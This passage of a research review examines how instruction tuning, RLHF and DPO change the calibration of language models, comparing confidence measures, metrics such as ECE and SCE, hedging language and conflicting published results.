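| DPO on corrected confidence | 0.647 | 0.195 | 0.842 |
| Reinforcement learning for correct claims | 0.659 | 0.189 | 0.848 |

The last column again shows accuracy plus ECE. The first row isn't comparable with the starting model's 0.124, because that figure used confidence from token probabilities and the later figures use confidence stated as a number.

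DPO improved calibration here because it learned from pairs of responses that made the same claims but had different confidence scores. In the preferred response, another model had corrected the scores to match a fact-check. By the estimates in the table, higher accuracy accounts for nearly two thirds of the fall in ECE and lower confidence for the rest. On FactBench, the DPO stage barely changed ECE, from 0.157 to 0.159, but raised AUROC from 0.605 to 0.648.

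In the final stage, Liu and Wang kept the reward for correct claims from affecting the tokens that express confidence. They report that a single reward for both correctness and calibration encourages the model to state high confidence everywhere.

Base models are often missing from these studies because they are hard to test. Müller and colleagues left base models out of their experiment on long scientific answers because these models did not follow the task well enough. The average answer length ranged from 286 to 2,403 tokens across question sets, but each answer led to a conclusion that the researchers could check automatically. For the instruct and reasoning models, agreement between the conclusions of ten responses was well calibrated, while stated confidence and measures based on token probabilities were not.

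That result is encouraging for aligned models, but it concerns long reasoning with one final answer, and a biography has no final answer to compare. Like any ECE from a study without base models, the result also can't show whether alignment made calibration better or worse. Comparing base and aligned models on biographies should be feasible, since *LitCab* got usable biographies from the base model LLaMA-13B by putting five examples in the prompt.

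### Certainty in words

Readers of a long answer can usually judge the model's confidence only from phrases such as "I'm certain" or "perhaps", and the answer often contains none. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) studied how models use these phrases and how readers interpret them.

In one study, 25 people read the openings of answers to difficult questions about capital cities and said whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They said they would rely on answers with emphatic openings about 90% of the time and on those with hedged openings about 10% of the time. Plain openings, such as "The answer is", got the same result as emphatic ones, so a model that never hedges seems confident about everything.

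Zhou and colleagues gave nine GPT, Claude and Llama 2 models multiple-choice questions from MMLU. With an ordinary prompt, at most 5% of the responses expressed any certainty or doubt. When other prompts drew out such expressions, 53% of emphatic answers and 32% of hedged answers were right. The wording was therefore some guide to accuracy, although nearly half of the emphatic answers were wrong.

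In the study's comparison of training stages, the base and supervised versions of GPT-3 hedged more often than they emphasized, while the RLHF version emphasized more often than it hedged. Llama 2's base and chat versions differed in the same way, although the chat version had supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF. These results show that aligned models sound more certain. Testing whether their wording is also less well calibrated would require the accuracy of emphatic and hedged answers at each stage.

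Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause in an open reward model from OpenAssistant, which they used to score openings of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings received an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The model therefore strongly penalized doubt but did not favour emphasis, whereas Leng and colleagues found a preference for high numerical confidence scores.

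The preference data behind the reward model showed a similar but much weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of preferred ones. In direct comparisons, people chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text. If reward scores are read as log-odds, as is usual, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings means odds of about 360 to 1 in favor of the plain ones. The reward model therefore seems to have greatly exaggerated a small human preference. Some of the exaggeration may come from the test, because the openings contained no answer and so were unlike the responses the reward model was trained on.

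The effect on readers can last. In another experiment, people answered 50 questions with help from a simulated assistant that gave five emphatic but wrong answers among the first 20. Their decisions were right 76% of the time in those rounds and 86% afterwards, when the assistant's wording was reliable again. When the assistant had instead wrongly hedged five correct answers, people's later decisions were right 98% of the time.

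Zhou and colleagues took these measurements between June and November 2023, and current models may hedge more or less often. The questions were also short. An essay can state one claim firmly and qualify the next. To measure its calibration, researchers would have to match each expression of confidence or doubt to its claim, then check whether the firmly stated claims are right more often than the qualified ones.

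## Measurement choices and results that conflict

Four studies compared Llama 3.1 8B with its instruct version, and they disagree about whether tuning harmed its calibration.

| Study | Questions | Measure of confidence | ECE, base | ECE, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | MMLU | Option letter | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Hu and colleagues | MMLU-Pro | Probability of the chosen option | 0.059 | 0.191 |
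| Huang and colleagues | Trivia | Average token probability | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* | Intent of a request | Probability of the whole label | 0.396 | 0.329 |

The models are the same in each row, so the disagreement must come from the questions, the prompts or the measure of confidence. These choices also explain many other conflicts in this literature, although few researchers have tested them one at a time.

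### Three measures of confidence and two of error

Oh and Hwang varied the measurement deliberately. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on five multiple-choice tests: ARC-Easy (school science), HellaSwag, MedMCQA, MMLU and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). The prompts contained no solved examples. They measured confidence in three ways:

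- The sum method adds up the scores of all the tokens in an option's text.
- The minimum method uses only the lowest-scoring token in that text.
- The letter method uses the score of the option's letter.

With the sum method, ECE fell after tuning in some cases, including OLMo 7B and Qwen 72B on HellaSwag and Llama 3 8B on the humanities subjects of MMLU. In the same cases, Oh and Hwang found that static calibration error (SCE) rose or hardly changed.

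*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) introduced SCE because ECE considers only the highest probability on each question. SCE bins the probabilities of every option, separately for each of the $K$ options, and averages the results:

$$\text{SCE} = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k,\,b} n_{kb}\,\bigl|a_{kb}-c_{kb}\bigr|.$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, and $n_{kb}$ is the number where option $k$'s probability falls in bin $b$. For those questions, $c_{kb}$ is the option's mean probability and $a_{kb}$ is the share where that option is correct.

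An invented example shows how ECE can fall while SCE rises. Each cell gives the probability the model assigns to an option, then how often that option is correct. The model's first choice is equally likely to be any of the four letters.

| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 0.40, right 55% | 0.60, right 55% |
| Second choice | 0.20, right 15% | 0.30, right 15% |
| Third and fourth choices, each | 0.20, right 15% | 0.05, right 15% |
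| ECE | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| SCE | 0.075 | 0.10 |

Tuning has made the probability of the chosen answer more accurate and the probabilities of the other answers less accurate. The tuned model is therefore better for someone who uses only the chosen answer's probability, but the base model may be better for someone who uses all four, for example to weigh how harmful each possible mistake would be.

SCE didn't always rise either. With the minimum method, it fell for Llama 3 8B by 1.25% on HellaSwag and 2.67% on PIQA, and for Mistral 7B by 6.08% on HellaSwag and 6.28% on PIQA. With the letter method, it rose in every model on every set of questions. OLMo 7B had the largest percentage increase on every set and Qwen2 72B the smallest.

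The decreases are weak evidence that tuning helped. Oh and Hwang introduced the minimum method for options that share most of their text, such as four masses that differ only in the power of ten. But if the least likely token is in the opening that all four options share, they all get the same score. The sum method avoids this problem because a shared opening adds the same amount to each option's score, and that amount cancels out when the scores become probabilities.

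### Choosing the stricter metric afterwards

Oh and Hwang write that they focused on SCE because it had risen consistently with the sum method. They then conclude that alignment consistently harms calibration "under stricter analysis conditions". This reasoning is partly circular, because they chose the metric based on the result they then reported.

Some good reasons to use SCE don't depend on the results. With unlimited data and bins, SCE is zero only if the probabilities of every option are calibrated, whereas ECE can be zero even if some aren't. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also cites experiments in which metrics that cover all the options assessed calibration error better than ECE did. Oh and Hwang would have been justified in choosing SCE for these reasons before running the comparison. They could also have reported both metrics throughout, since ECE is more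 relevant when only the chosen answer matters.

Selection alone probably doesn't explain the result for option letters. Three measures of confidence and two of error give six combinations. Suppose tuning had no real effect, and each model was equally likely to get better or worse on all the questions together. A given combination would then show harm in all seven models with probability 1/128, and at least one of the six would do so at most 5% of the time. Other researchers have also found higher ECE on option letters after tuning, so the finding doesn't depend on SCE.

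The broader claim is less secure because the evidence supports harm to the calibration of option-letter probabilities, while the results for whole answers are mixed. Even if the letter method is stricter, it isn't necessarily the right measure for a model that writes out its answers.

### Better calibration on intent classification

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (July 2026) gives the clearest contrary results. For each request to a voice assistant, the models had to write out one of 60 labels, without seeing solved examples. The table gives each value before and after instruction tuning for all eight pairs.

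| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.234 → 0.342 | 0.074 → 0.124 | 0.148 → 0.155 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.496 → 0.580 | 0.098 → 0.207 | 0.189 → 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.622 → 0.650 | 0.220 → 0.085 | 0.228 → 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.694 → 0.624 | 0.173 → 0.066 | 0.153 → 0.160 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.158 → 0.296 | 0.157 → 0.179 | 0.153 → 0.218 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.604 → 0.438 | 0.380 → 0.448 | 0.324 → 0.370 |
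| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.688 → 0.642 | 0.396 → 0.329 | 0.316 → 0.305 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.650 → 0.622 | 0.171 → 0.249 | 0.188 → 0.251 |

ECE improved in three pairs, but the Brier score improved in only two. In Qwen2.5 7B, ECE fell by 0.107 while the Brier score got slightly worse. This is consistent with a real gain in calibration, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy, which fell by 0.070. Always stating the model's overall accuracy as the confidence would give a Brier score of 0.212 for the base model and 0.235 for the tuned one. The base model's actual score was 0.059 lower than this baseline and the tuned model's was 0.075 lower, so the tuned model's confidence was more informative by this standard, even though its answers were less accurate.

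Lower accuracy may also have lowered its ECE. If both versions were underconfident at every confidence level, mean confidence rose from 0.521 to 0.558 while accuracy fell toward it, and about two thirds of that reduction in ECE came from the loss of accuracy. The published figures don't show whether the models were underconfident, since ECE ignores the direction of the error.

The base version of Llama 3.1 8B must have been underconfident on some of its answers, because its ECE of 0.396 is above its error rate of 0.312. A model that is overconfident in every bin can't have an ECE higher than its error rate. The instruct version could be overconfident, because its ECE of 0.329 is below its error rate of 0.358. Tuning may have turned severe underconfidence into severe overconfidence, and the lower ECE would make that change look like an improvement.

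The confidence measure makes underconfidence likely because it multiplies the probabilities of all the generated tokens without correcting for length, so longer labels get lower confidence. If a model wrote further text on the same line, such as the start of another query, the marking program could ignore it, but the extra tokens would apparently still have lowered the confidence. The paper acknowledges that these probabilities only approximate confidence in a label, and it doesn't report how often the models' output wasn't a valid label.

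### Better calibration after RLHF, but no discrimination

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, report a different kind of exception. They compared Llama 3.1 70B with Nemotron, which they describe as a variant trained only with RLHF. Each model answered 200 SimpleQA questions 16 times each at temperature 0.5. Confidence in an answer was the share of non-refusal samples that agreed with it. After RLHF, calibration error fell from 0.365 to 0.325, but AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than chance.

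The error here is the root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. If half the answers are in bins with a gap of 0.1 and half are in bins with a gap of 0.5, ECE is 0.30 and the root-mean-square error is 0.36.

The two changes are compatible, since a model that gives every answer the same confidence can still be perfectly calibrated. In an extreme case from the paper, Llama 3.2 3B had a calibration error of 0.000 for stated confidence, apparently because it got every answer wrong and gave each a probability of zero. Its error was 0.364 when confidence was measured by agreement among samples.

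This is poor evidence about what RLHF does to a base model. The appendix lists the same "before" figures, 0.365 and 0.591, for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and none of the nine models it covers is a base model. The comparison was therefore probably between two post-trained models.

Both changes could also be due to chance. With 200 questions, accuracy has a standard error of about 0.03, so a difference of 0.04 in calibration error is small. The fall in AUROC is larger but still inconclusive, because each AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.05 if a fifth of the answers were right.

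Other choices in the same study changed calibration error by more than RLHF did. Asking Llama 3 8B Instruct to think step by step lowered its error from 0.271 to 0.212. Using 16 samples per question instead of 4 lowered the average error over six models from 0.436 to 0.339. Studies that draw different numbers of samples can therefore report different errors for equally well-calibrated models.

### Bins and random error

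ECE also changes with the number and placement of the bins. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) calls this one of the most frequent criticisms of the measure and illustrates it by regrouping nine answers from 5 bins into 10.

If a perfectly calibrated model gives 500 answers, with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, random error alone produces an average ECE of about 0.03 with 5 bins, 0.045 with 10 and 0.06 with 20. The average rises because with more bins, each bin holds fewer answers. The intent study used 500 requests and 10 bins, so the tuned Qwen2.5 7B's ECE of 0.066 is not far from what a perfectly calibrated model might get.

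Bins that each hold the same number of answers reduce the problem. *Understanding Model Calibration* cites evidence that they give a less biased estimate than bins of equal width, and *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* cites evidence that the estimate depends less on the number of bins.

But binning can't explain the large calibration losses in chat models. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, wherever the bin boundaries lie. Random error mostly inflates the small ECEs of well-calibrated base models, which makes the loss after tuning look slightly smaller than it is.

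### Solved examples in the prompt

Including solved examples in the prompt can change measured calibration much more than binning does. A base model tested without them can look so underconfident that tuning appears to improve calibration, as He and colleagues found. Huang and colleagues gave examples only to the base model in their template test, which also makes the comparison unfair.

The intent study offers weak evidence that examples in the prompt can matter a lot, though only for accuracy. On the eight data sets tested without examples, the instruct version had higher average accuracy in every comparable pair. On ATIS, a set of airline requests tested with five solved examples in the prompt, the base version was more accurate in six of the eight pairs. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.798 on ATIS before tuning and 0.462 after. This comparison can't isolate the effect of examples because the data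 sets differ, and about three quarters of the ATIS requests have the same label. Still, the reversal is a good reason to repeat the calibration test with examples in the prompt.

### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Most tests on option letters take the letter with the highest next-token probability as the answer, without letting the model finish its response. This was reasonable for base models, whose continuations were often hard to interpret. But a chat model may begin its response with "The" or "Sure" and then give a different answer from the letter that was most probable at the start.

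*My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresent what instruction-tuned models write, especially when a sensitive question may lead to a refusal. Choices based on these probabilities were also more sensitive to prompt format, and more biased towards particular options, than written answers. *Look at the Text* (2024) shows a similar mismatch in Llama-2-7B-Chat and reports that models generally scored higher on MMLU when judged by their written answers.

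Higher accuracy would reduce measured overconfidence if the confidences stayed the same. If the two answers differ on 10% of questions, scoring the written answers instead can change each bin's accuracy by at most the share of mismatches in that bin, so ECE can change by at most 0.10. A mismatch that large would matter for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where tuning raised ECE by about 0.10, but it couldn't account for Gemma 3 4B's increase of 0.36.

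When the answer letters have a combined probability of only 0.02, the letter test rescales a tiny part of the distribution, and the result may be a poor measure of how sure the model is of the answer it goes on to write. Using the probability of an option's full text avoids this first-token problem, but *My Answer is C* doubts that this method is reliable and calls for similar tests of it. That doubt applies to the sum and minimum methods used by Oh and Hwang.

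Nobody appears to have removed the questions with mismatched answers and remeasured the loss of calibration between a base model and its chat version. But Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement among complete written answers and still found many instruct models overconfident, so the mismatch can't fully explain the loss.

### Answer length

The clearest measured effect is that of answer length in the SFT checkpoint of the Zephyr models. Because this checkpoint answers in full sentences, Huang and colleagues found almost no high-confidence errors at a threshold of 0.95, but slightly more than in the base model at a threshold of 0.80.

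Suppose a model gives each of the three tokens in a name a probability of 0.99. If it writes only the name, the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.99. If it adds eight ordinary words with a probability of 0.80 each, the mean drops to 0.85 and the answer no longer counts as confident, even though the probability of the name hasn't changed.

Extra words can also have the opposite effect. If a response has 29 tokens with probability 0.99 and one key token with probability 0.50, the mean is 0.97, so the answer still passes the threshold. This may have contributed to the many high-confidence errors in Zephyr's DPO checkpoint, whose answers were longer still.

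The preprint attributes another difference partly to answer length. Before further training, Mistral's instruct model made high-confidence errors on 13.2% of a pilot set of 2,000 questions and 7.25% of the full set. Answers averaged 3.2 tokens in the pilot and 4.5 in the full set. The pilot also favoured better-known subjects, so the effect of length is uncertain.

Measuring only the tokens of the name would remove most of the effect.

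### Testing only the confident answers

Results also conflict on whether agreement among samples still separates right from wrong answers after tuning. Huang and colleagues reported that semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in instruct models. Cox and colleagues used a related measure on TriviaQA and found a much smaller drop, from 0.875 to 0.792, in Llama 2 7B.

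The difference may come from which answers were tested. In an appendix to the preprint, agreement among ten samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen, but the test included only answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. A model tends to repeat such answers, so there is little disagreement among its samples. If the main result of 0.51 comes from a similar selection, it does not measure how well agreement works on all questions.

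### The main conflicts

The next table lists the main conflicts between published results. A test counts as direct only if it changed the suspected cause and kept the rest of the measurement the same.

| Conflicting results | Likely cause | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning improves Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on intent labels but harms them on MMLU-Pro | Base models are underconfident when the prompt doesn't show them how to answer | Partly: He and colleagues tested examples on option letters, but nobody has on intent labels |
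| ECE falls in some of the pairs tested by Oh and Hwang, while SCE rises or hardly changes | ECE ignores the probabilities of rejected options | Partly: they applied both metrics to the same results but didn't analyse the rejected options separately |
| SCE falls in four cases with the minimum method but rises in all with option letters | The minimum method can depend on a token that all the options share | No: they compared the methods but didn't test this explanation |
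| RLHF lowers calibration error in the study by Matta and colleagues, but GPT-4's calibration got worse after post-training | The starting model was probably already post-trained, and the sample was small | No |
| Zhu and colleagues see no harm from PPO, but confidence rises during PPO in Alpaca-Farm | Zhu and colleagues trained only a small number of added weights during PPO | No: they tested this restriction for SFT but not for PPO |
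| SFT on Alpaca harms calibration, but SFT in the study by Xie and colleagues improves it | Xie and colleagues trained on correct answers to the same tasks they tested | No |
| High-confidence errors almost vanish after SFT in Zephyr's line but quadruple in Tülu 3 | Zephyr's SFT model answers in full sentences | Partly: a lower threshold reverses the result for Zephyr, but nobody has scored the names alone |
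| The chat template has a small average effect on MMLU but a large one on trivia | The trivia test also changed the instructions and examples | No |
| Agreement among samples is useless after tuning in one study and still useful in another | One study may have tested only confident answers | No |
| Option-letter probabilities in tuned Mistral models are unusually good in the study by Müller and colleagues and unusually poor in the study by Moore and colleagues | The studies used different questions and possibly different releases of the models | No |
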